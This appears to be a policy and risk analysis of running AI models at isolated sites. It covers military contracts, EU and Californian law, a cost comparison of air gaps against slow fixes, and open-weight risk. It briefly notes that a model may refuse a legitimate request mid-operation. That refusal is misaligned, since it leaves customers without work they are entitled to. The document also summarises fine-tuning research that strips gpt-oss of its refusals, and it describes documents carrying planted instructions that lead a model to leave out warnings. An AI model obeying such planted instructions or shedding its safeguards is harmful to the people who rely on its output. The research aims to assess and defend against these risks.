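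Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

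### Influence through the next version

The two courts disagreed more about the law than the technology. Neither decision depended on a finding that Anthropic could reach a running model, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

A developer keeps some influence over a customer that runs its model behind an air gap, because a customer that wants better models depends on whoever trains them. The developer can add a restriction to the next version or refuse to supply it. But this is a much weaker power than being able to shut the model down remotely. The customer can test the new version, reject it and keep running the old one, so it has months to find another supplier.

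A model that never changes can also surprise its users by refusing a request during an operation that nobody thought to test. Neither an air gap nor a contract that permits all lawful uses prevents this, because the refusal comes from the model's weights. The customer can reduce the risk by testing the model on realistic tasks and keeping a second model ready. Excluding one supplier doesn't remove the problem, since the government conceded that other opaque models are just as risky.

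### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes parts of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

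OpenAI relies more on technical control than Anthropic did. It provides the models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field. It runs the safety stack itself, including classifiers it can update, and says this lets it check independently that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part. If the government breaks the contract, OpenAI can end it.

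The Pentagon had banned Anthropic for fear of interference, yet it accepted OpenAI, which has more continuing control over its models. OpenAI can change a filter during an operation, which Anthropic could not do. The Pentagon might answer that OpenAI had accepted its terms and given it less reason to expect a dispute. But that argument rests on trust and gives little technical reassurance.

Critics doubted that the safeguards would work. Lin's order quotes a leaked memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor and wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for its tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views.

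The published wording gives better grounds for doubt. It rules out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen it. But the published excerpts give a date for only one policy document, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. On 2 March OpenAI added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. The word "deliberately" leaves it unclear whether the ban covers data on Americans that an agency collects while looking for someone else.

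A classifier can't settle such arguments either. It might recognise a request to match names with phone locations, but the prompt may not show whose phones they are or whether a judge has approved the search. OpenAI staff with security clearances could ask, if the Pentagon lets them see enough. They would also have to work from inside the network if it has no outside connection, and someone would have to carry in each new classifier.

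Google and xAI have not published comparable excerpts. According to press reports, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. Its agreement reportedly includes language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto the government's decisions. Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request, which would give the government much of the control that OpenAI says it kept.

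### Should the customer or the developer decide?

The customer's best argument is that it answers for what it does with the model. A government is accountable to voters and courts for its use of force, and a hospital is accountable to its patients. Amodei himself wrote that making operational decisions is the military's role, not a private company's. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the Pentagon in court, argues that a supplier of essential AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Even if the supplier means no harm, a commander must plan for a possible refusal.

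Customers abroad have another reason to want control. The US directive of June cut them off from Fable 5 too. A foreign ministry can't vote in American elections, and it may not be able to challenge such an order in an American court.

But a customer with full control can use the model to harm others. A police force that compiles files on peaceful protesters won't stop itself, and the people in the files don't know the model exists. The law is supposed to protect them, but it works slowly when a programme is secret, and the government that uses the model may also decide how to interpret the law.

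The developer can argue that it knows best how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer may learn from its hosted customers that a version is dangerous before any isolated customer notices. It may also have to pay for damage the model causes, and it is hard to justify making a company liable for a product it is not allowed to fix.

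But the developer is unelected and can be wrong. It may exaggerate a danger to protect its reputation, or stop an old version to sell a new one. A mechanism for stopping models at many sites would also attract attackers, as the management link to Viasat's modems did.

Sharing control works best for changes to the model. The developer signs an update, the customer tests it, and neither can change the model without the other. Claude Gov already worked much like this, with the cloud provider as a third party that had to agree. This arrangement causes delays, which the developer and customer can reduce by agreeing on a faster process for updating filters.

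The right to stop the model is harder to share, because if both sides must agree, either can keep a dangerous version running. Who holds that right should depend on who would suffer from a mistake. The developer could reasonably have the right to shut down a research assistant, but a power plant's operator should decide whether to shut down a model in its control room. The developer could still insist that a person check the model's answers until the operator installs a fix.

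The developer and the customer can agree on forbidden uses before delivery, so that nobody has to call the developer during an operation. The contract would list the limits and exceptions, and a security-cleared inspector would review the logs afterwards. The commander would know in advance what is allowed, and the developer would have some assurance that the limits were followed, but only if the customer lets the inspector in. A government also has powers that no contract can remove, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed.

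### The EU AI Act relies on customers to report back

The EU AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, so it doesn't apply in many of the places where air gaps are most common. If a ministry also uses such a system for civilian work, the exemption doesn't cover that use.

The Act is strictest on high-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids, select job applicants or assess evidence for the police. A law firm's document assistant would not normally count as high-risk. The high-risk rules were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

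The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system.

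The Act also puts duties on the customer, which makes it more useful for isolated sites than the other laws here. The customer must monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider about a serious incident immediately. If the customer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A customer that is a police force doesn't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

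A provider with no access to the machine can meet most of its duties by collecting what customers send and passing on what it learns. It is less clear whether it can meet a duty to recall the system. The Act defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return, removal from service or disabling. A provider that phones the site and sends written instructions has probably taken such a measure, even if the customer ignores them. A regulator could still ask why the provider sold a system it had no way to recall.

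Customers can take over the provider's role without meaning to. If a company turns a general-purpose model into a tool for rejecting job applicants, it may become the provider and have to meet the provider's duties. Retraining a system that is already high-risk can have the same effect. A customer that adapts an air-gapped model should therefore settle who counts as the provider before it starts.

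The rules also discourage some owners from updating old systems, when a safety law should encourage it. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company with an isolated system could therefore stay exempt by refusing major updates.

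Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since 2 August 2026. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer should report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. A developer whose weights are on 50 customers' premises therefore needs each customer to report thefts quickly. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer couldn't do this at an isolated site by itself.

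### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that can connect to another device or a network. It still applies to air-gapped products, because the server connects to other machines in the building. The Act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, and products designed specifically to process classified information.

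Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both deadlines start when the manufacturer learns of the attack, so a customer that doesn't report it can delay the warning without putting the manufacturer in breach. If a site discovers an attack just after sending its monthly report and waits for the next one, the authorities may hear of it a month late.

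From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Automatic updates should be the default where suitable, but according to the law's preamble they may disrupt industrial sites. An isolated customer can therefore keep control over installation, but the manufacturer must still produce the updates and make them available. For a closed model delivered to a site, this duty clearly covers flaws in the serving software. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw, so a customer that wants five years of new filters should put them in the contract.

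### Who pays when an update is missing

The new EU Product Liability Directive, which each member state applies through its national law, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for death, injury, and damage to their private property or data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Companies can't claim under it, so a bank that loses money through a model's error has to rely on its contract.

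A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the product probably wasn't defective when it went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from missing safety updates that were within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply an update, so a developer can have control without a network connection. But the directive's preamble says a manufacturer shouldn't be liable for a missing update if the owner received it and didn't install it.

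Suppose a hospital runs an isolated model on the 95-day schedule, and someone discovers that a new trick makes it leave out drug warnings. The developer finishes a fix on day 5 and delivers it on day 50. The hospital tests it and installs it on day 95. If a missing warning injures a patient on day 30, the developer is in a weak position because it had a fix and could have sent a courier. If the injury happens on day 70, the developer can point out that the hospital already had the update. The patient might then have a claim against the hospital under other law.

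The developer needs evidence for that defence. A signed receipt shows when the developer delivered the update, and the site's version reports show when staff installed it. Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and may presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. If the developer's only records are in the hospital's locked machine room, it needs a contractual right to copies.

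Some of the responsibility can move to the customer or another supplier. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can become liable as its manufacturer. That could include a company that retrains a model. Free open-source software is exempt when its makers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product and sells it is liable for the defects. The supplier and the customer can't remove an injured person's rights by contract, but they can agree which of them will pay.

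### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train the largest AI models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

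SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes tampering with weights, stealing them, and a developer losing control of a model, but only if death or injury results. A theft that has harmed nobody doesn't qualify, and neither does a steady stream of wrong answers. SB 53 doesn't require customers to report incidents to the developer, although members of the public can report them to the state. The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a contract for a classified site could forbid a report that the law would otherwise require.

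### What a contract has to secure

The table shows what each law requires of the developer (or of another company the law treats as the provider or manufacturer) and what that company needs from an isolated customer to comply.

| Law | When it applies | Main duty | What the contract should secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Monitor, report incidents, correct or recall | Regular data, and a named person who can stop the system |
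| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | Reduce serious risks, protect weights, report incidents | Security rules for the site, and immediate notice of a theft |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Report attacks; supply security updates | A phone call within hours of an attack, and a delivery route for updates |
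| Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Pay compensation for harm from defects | Receipts, version reports and copies of relevant logs |
| SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents | Notice of any death, injury or loss of control |

Most of these deadlines start only when the developer learns of a problem. A developer that wants to avoid work could therefore sell a model to an isolated site, ask for no reports, and might comply with the reporting rules for years without learning of any problems there. The AI Act's duty to collect data makes this harder for high-risk systems, but a law firm's document assistant would have no such protection unless the firm insisted on it.

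The contract should set deadlines, in hours, for the customer to report incidents, and say what the customer must report even if the details are secret. A message such as "Attackers have used a flaw in the serving software, and we have disconnected the server" reveals little about the site's work. If a third party, such as a cloud company, operates the machines, it needs the same duty, or a warning may go no further than that company.

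The customer should promise to test each safety fix within a fixed time, then either install it or explain its refusal in writing, as American power companies do under their security standard. The developer should promise to keep supplying fixes for the agreed period, even if the customer declines to buy the next model. Otherwise the developer could use security updates to impose new restrictions or higher prices.

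The contract also has to specify what happens if the customer and developer disagree. A customer may think a recall is a pretext, or a developer may suspect a forbidden use. They could name an outside expert with the necessary security clearance, who must decide within a few days. Until then, a default agreed in advance would apply. For example, the model might keep answering questions but lose access to its tools.

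Contracts with isolated customers are hard to enforce. If a customer breaks the contract, the developer can sue or withhold the next version, but suing may be impossible when the evidence is classified, and withholding an update leaves the site running an older, less safe model. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier to the Pentagon must also consider that the government may treat its refusal as a security risk.

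## When does isolation reduce the total risk?

Isolation stops attacks that come through a live link, but it also delays fixes, so flaws stay open for longer. A rough calculation comparing these effects suggests that an air gap is usually worth having against flaws that outsiders must reach over a network. It does little against wrong answers and misuse by authorised users, and it delays the fixes for them.

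### The cost of a link and the cost of slow fixes

If p is the chance that an attack comes through the link in a given year, and D is the damage such an attack does, then the expected damage from a live link is p × D a year. This includes damage from attacks that use stolen log-ins or misuse the management link. Those attacks can succeed even if the AI model has no flaws.

Slow fixing causes n × w × h of harm a year, where n is the number of serious flaws that people discover each year, w is the exposure window as a fraction of a year, and h is the harm one flaw does for each year it stays open. The product n × w is the total exposure in flaw-years. For example, four flaws that each stay open for three months add up to one flaw-year.

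Isolation reduces the total risk if it removes more cost from the link than it adds through slow fixing.

Suppose, for illustration, that people discover four serious flaws a year, and a fix takes 95 days to reach an isolated site, mostly because of deliveries and testing, but 6 days to reach a hosted model. That gives the isolated site 1.04 flaw-years of exposure and the hosted model 0.07. If a flaw does the same harm in both places, slower fixing adds about 0.98 flaw-years of harm. If the air gap removes nine tenths of the harm each flaw does, that difference falls to about 0.04.

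The last column of the table assumes that an attack through the link does $20 million of damage and that a flaw does $1 million of harm for each year it stays open.

| Kind of flaw | Hosted, in flaw-years | Isolated, in flaw-years of equal harm | Added by slower fixing | Isolation pays if the yearly chance of a link attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation doesn't reduce the harm | 0.066 | 1.041 | 0.975 | 4.9% |
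| Two flaws of each kind | 0.066 | 0.573 | 0.507 | 2.5% |
| Isolation removes nine tenths of the harm | 0.066 | 0.104 | 0.038 | 0.2% |

If isolation removed more than about 94% of the harm (1 − 6/95), the isolated site would have the lower total risk even if nobody ever attacked the link.

Isolation helps protect against security holes in the serving software, because an attacker has to get into the building or find someone to carry malware in. A model's tendency to misread tables does the same harm with or without a network, as does a jailbreak that an employee types in. Isolation helps only partly if an attacker hides instructions for the model in a document that staff later bring to the site. Without a connection, the model can't send secrets back to the attacker, but it could still follow an instruction to leave a warning out of its summary.

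The comparison also depends on how the customer would use a connection. A connected site that tests every update has a window of about 50 days, which gives it 0.55 flaw-years. Isolating that site adds about 0.49 flaw-years if isolation doesn't reduce the harm per flaw, and lowers the total by about 0.44 if it cuts that harm by nine tenths. A customer that would test updates for a month anyway therefore gives up less by isolating.

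The chance of an attack through the link is hard to estimate. The SANS Institute's survey suggests roughly 10% a year for a typical plant, since about a fifth of organisations had an incident and half of the incidents involved access from outside. But many of those incidents were probably minor, so the damage paired with that 10% should be less than $20 million. An isolated site can also be broken into, for example through an infected USB drive.

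### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation adds up all harm, regardless of who suffers it. Damage from a link attack falls mostly on the customer, but some of the harm from a jailbreak falls on outsiders. Suppose the customer bears only a fifth of the harm from flaws that isolation doesn't reduce. Isolation then lowers the customer's own risk once the chance of a link attack exceeds 1% a year, but it still lowers the total risk only above 4.9%. A developer may instead overrate the value of its own access, because it doesn't suffer when an intruder reads the customer's secrets.

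If the customer itself uses the model to harm others, as a police force might by compiling files on peaceful protesters, there is no flaw to fix, and the calculation does not include that harm.

The exposure window also starts only when somebody discovers a flaw, so it excludes any time the flaw existed before then. At an isolated site that shares no records, a flaw may go unnoticed for years.

Harm per year isn't constant either, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. For roughly $1,000 each, the model built working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. At that price, attackers can afford to study many fixes, so an isolated site that is three months behind on updates relies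 heavily on its air gap to keep them out.

Delivering a closed model adds a copy of the weights that someone could steal. But because updates arrive slowly, the site can avoid some faulty versions, and it can keep using the model if the supplier withdraws.

Averages are least useful for rare disasters. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of $200 billion in damage costs $200,000 a year on average, about as much as some of the ordinary costs in this section. But nobody can measure a chance that small, and if the true chance is ten times higher, the average cost is $2 million a year, which is enough to change the comparison.

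### Options between a full air gap and a permanent link

The next table applies the same measure to the middle options. Its results are based on two flaws of each kind, the same damage figures as before, and a 2% yearly chance of an attack through a permanent link. In this table, sites without a permanent link suffer only a tenth of the harm from flaws that outsiders must reach to exploit.

| Arrangement | Exposure window | Yearly chance of a link attack | Cost of slow fixing | Cost of the link | Total per year |
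|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap, quarterly delivery | 95 days | None | $570,000 | None | $570,000 |
| Air gap, reports out through a diode, fixes in by courier | 52 days | None | $310,000 | None | $310,000 |
| Link open for one hour a week | 54 days | 0.5% | $320,000 | $100,000 | $420,000 |
| Air gap, developer's staff on site | 37 days | None | $220,000 | None | $220,000 plus salaries |
| Vendor-run, customer tests each update | 50 days | 2% | $550,000 | $400,000 | $950,000 |
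| Vendor-run, updates installed at once | 6 days | 2% | $70,000 | $400,000 | $470,000 |

The vendor-run installation's ranking depends heavily on the chance of an attack through its link. At 2%, with immediate updates, the installation costs less than the air gap with quarterly deliveries but more than the air gap with a courier. At about 1.2%, it would cost the same as the courier arrangement, and at 0.2% its total would fall to about $110,000, the lowest in the table. A customer that accepts a permanent link and still tests every update for a month bears the costs of both the link and the delay.

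One-way reporting doesn't bring fixes in, so the shorter window in the table comes from the courier. The diode helps most with flaws that only this site has discovered. If the developer learns of such a flaw at the next quarterly delivery and brings the fix at the following one, the window averages about 180 days. A same-day report cuts the average to 95 days, or to 52 if a courier brings the fix. An intelligence agency may still refuse to let any report out.

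A link that opens for one hour a week is closed more than 99% of the time, but its risk in the table is still a quarter of a permanent link's, because an intruder who already controls the supplier's end can wait for it to open. In the attack on Viasat's network, many modems went offline within about 45 minutes, so a one-hour opening would have been long enough. A supplier with many customers should open each customer's link at a different time, so that an intruder can't reach them all at once.

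Developer staff on site shorten the window because they know what changed in each version and can test it faster. The table is based on the assumption that they halve the month of testing and bring fixes in themselves. Compared with the courier arrangement, they save about $90,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one engineer. They make more sense where flaws do far more harm than assumed here, or where the site is so secret that no useful report can leave it. They also increase the number of people with access to the customer's secrets.

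### Testing a model that nobody can recall

A developer that can't count on withdrawing a model has to find the worst problems before delivery. The best public example is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people download the model over three million times a month, and OpenAI can't reverse the release.

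Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, so testing how reliably the released version refuses harmful requests doesn't show how dangerous it could become. Developers of open-weight models had often run such tests, but in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

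The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to find errors they had planted in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden code.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. It did about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. It scored below o3 in hacking, and no model could break into the simulated company networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b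 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more capability from the model. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. An air-gapped model has no browser, but anyone who stole its weights could add one.

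Such tests also go out of date as models improve. In August 2025, every model the researchers had evaluated was well below High in hacking. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A worst-case test of a model like that would probably rule out delivering it to a site where nobody outside can monitor or withdraw it.

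### What the safety frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new safety review. It says testers should retrain the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights, and should treat any one-time result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Delivering a closed model to a disconnected site also changes the conditions of use, so it should probably prompt the same review.

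The framework lets OpenAI defend a release by arguing that the model resists misuse, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Behind an air gap, the monitoring argument depends on the customer's own reviewer. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026 because its models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

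For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make catastrophic harm by small groups significantly more likely. Anthropic expects that developers will need to limit the model's behaviour, detect misuse quickly, or both. For more capable models, the policy recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, a level at which outside organisations should never have access to the weights. A developer that followed this advice would struggle to justify putting such a model on a customer's hardware. An Anthropic officer must also check major contracts, including deployment partnerships, against the policy.

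*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, gives the most specific advice for models that leave the developer's control. It sets stricter limits for open weights than for hosted models with the same abilities, because the developer can't add safeguards later. It recommends that testers try retraining the model and editing its weights before a release, to see what a well-funded attacker could get out of it, and that they test again after any major change to the model or its tools.

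The framework also recommends releasing riskier models in stages. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights last. Z.AI sells its own models and helped write the framework, so it has an interest in presenting staged release as good practice.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training and found no substantial effect on its biology scores, but this is compatible with their view, since a model can still learn a subject from half the material. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it later, and an isolated biological laboratory may have plenty of it in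 its own files.

A closed model behind an air gap is less exposed than open weights, because one known customer holds it and the hardware makes copying harder. But someone with time alone at the machine may be able to defeat that protection, so the developer should still run the worst-case test with the refusals and the safety stack removed. If the model stays below the danger level in that test, the main remaining risk is ordinary error, which the customer can help test for using its own documents. If it doesn't, the developer should keep the model hosted or deliver a weaker one. Before anyone relies on the model, the site should practise switching it off and restoring an earlier version.

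### If the customer runs open weights instead

A developer that refuses to deliver its best model may not prevent much harm, because the customer can download the best open-weight model instead and run it with no safety stack. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December this model trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

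The strength of this argument depends on how many refused customers would switch to an open-weight model. Suppose an isolated open-weight model carries one and a half times the risk of the closed model they wanted. Refusing these customers then reduces the total risk only if fewer than two thirds of them switch. Some won't, because they lack the engineers to run a large model themselves or because their rules forbid models from certain countries.

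The gap is also wider for some dangerous abilities. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking, and in October Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. If that gap holds, open-weight models would reach Astra's September level in hacking around March or April 2027. Even a few months could give defenders time to use the closed models to find and fix flaws first.

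If every developer reasons that somebody else will release a dangerous model anyway, the risk can rise without anyone taking a large step. Ten releases that each add 5% to the risk raise it by 63% in total. Wallace and colleagues therefore warn developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as how much it adds to the risk from existing models. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

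Many customers would choose open weights even if no developer had refused them. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists private hosting, lower costs and a model that the provider can't change or shut down among the advantages. It also quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A ministry that fears losing its supplier in a crisis may be willing to give up three months of progress for a model nobody can withdraw.

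A developer that wants to compete for such customers could deliver a closed model that is already a few months old. By then, customers using the hosted version would have found many of its faults, and a thief would gain little beyond what he could download as open weights. The delay would have to be closer to seven months for open-weight models to catch up in hacking ability. But the customer would also be getting roughly what open-weight models already offer, so the developer would have to attract the customer with the safety stack, the testing and a reliable supply of fixes.
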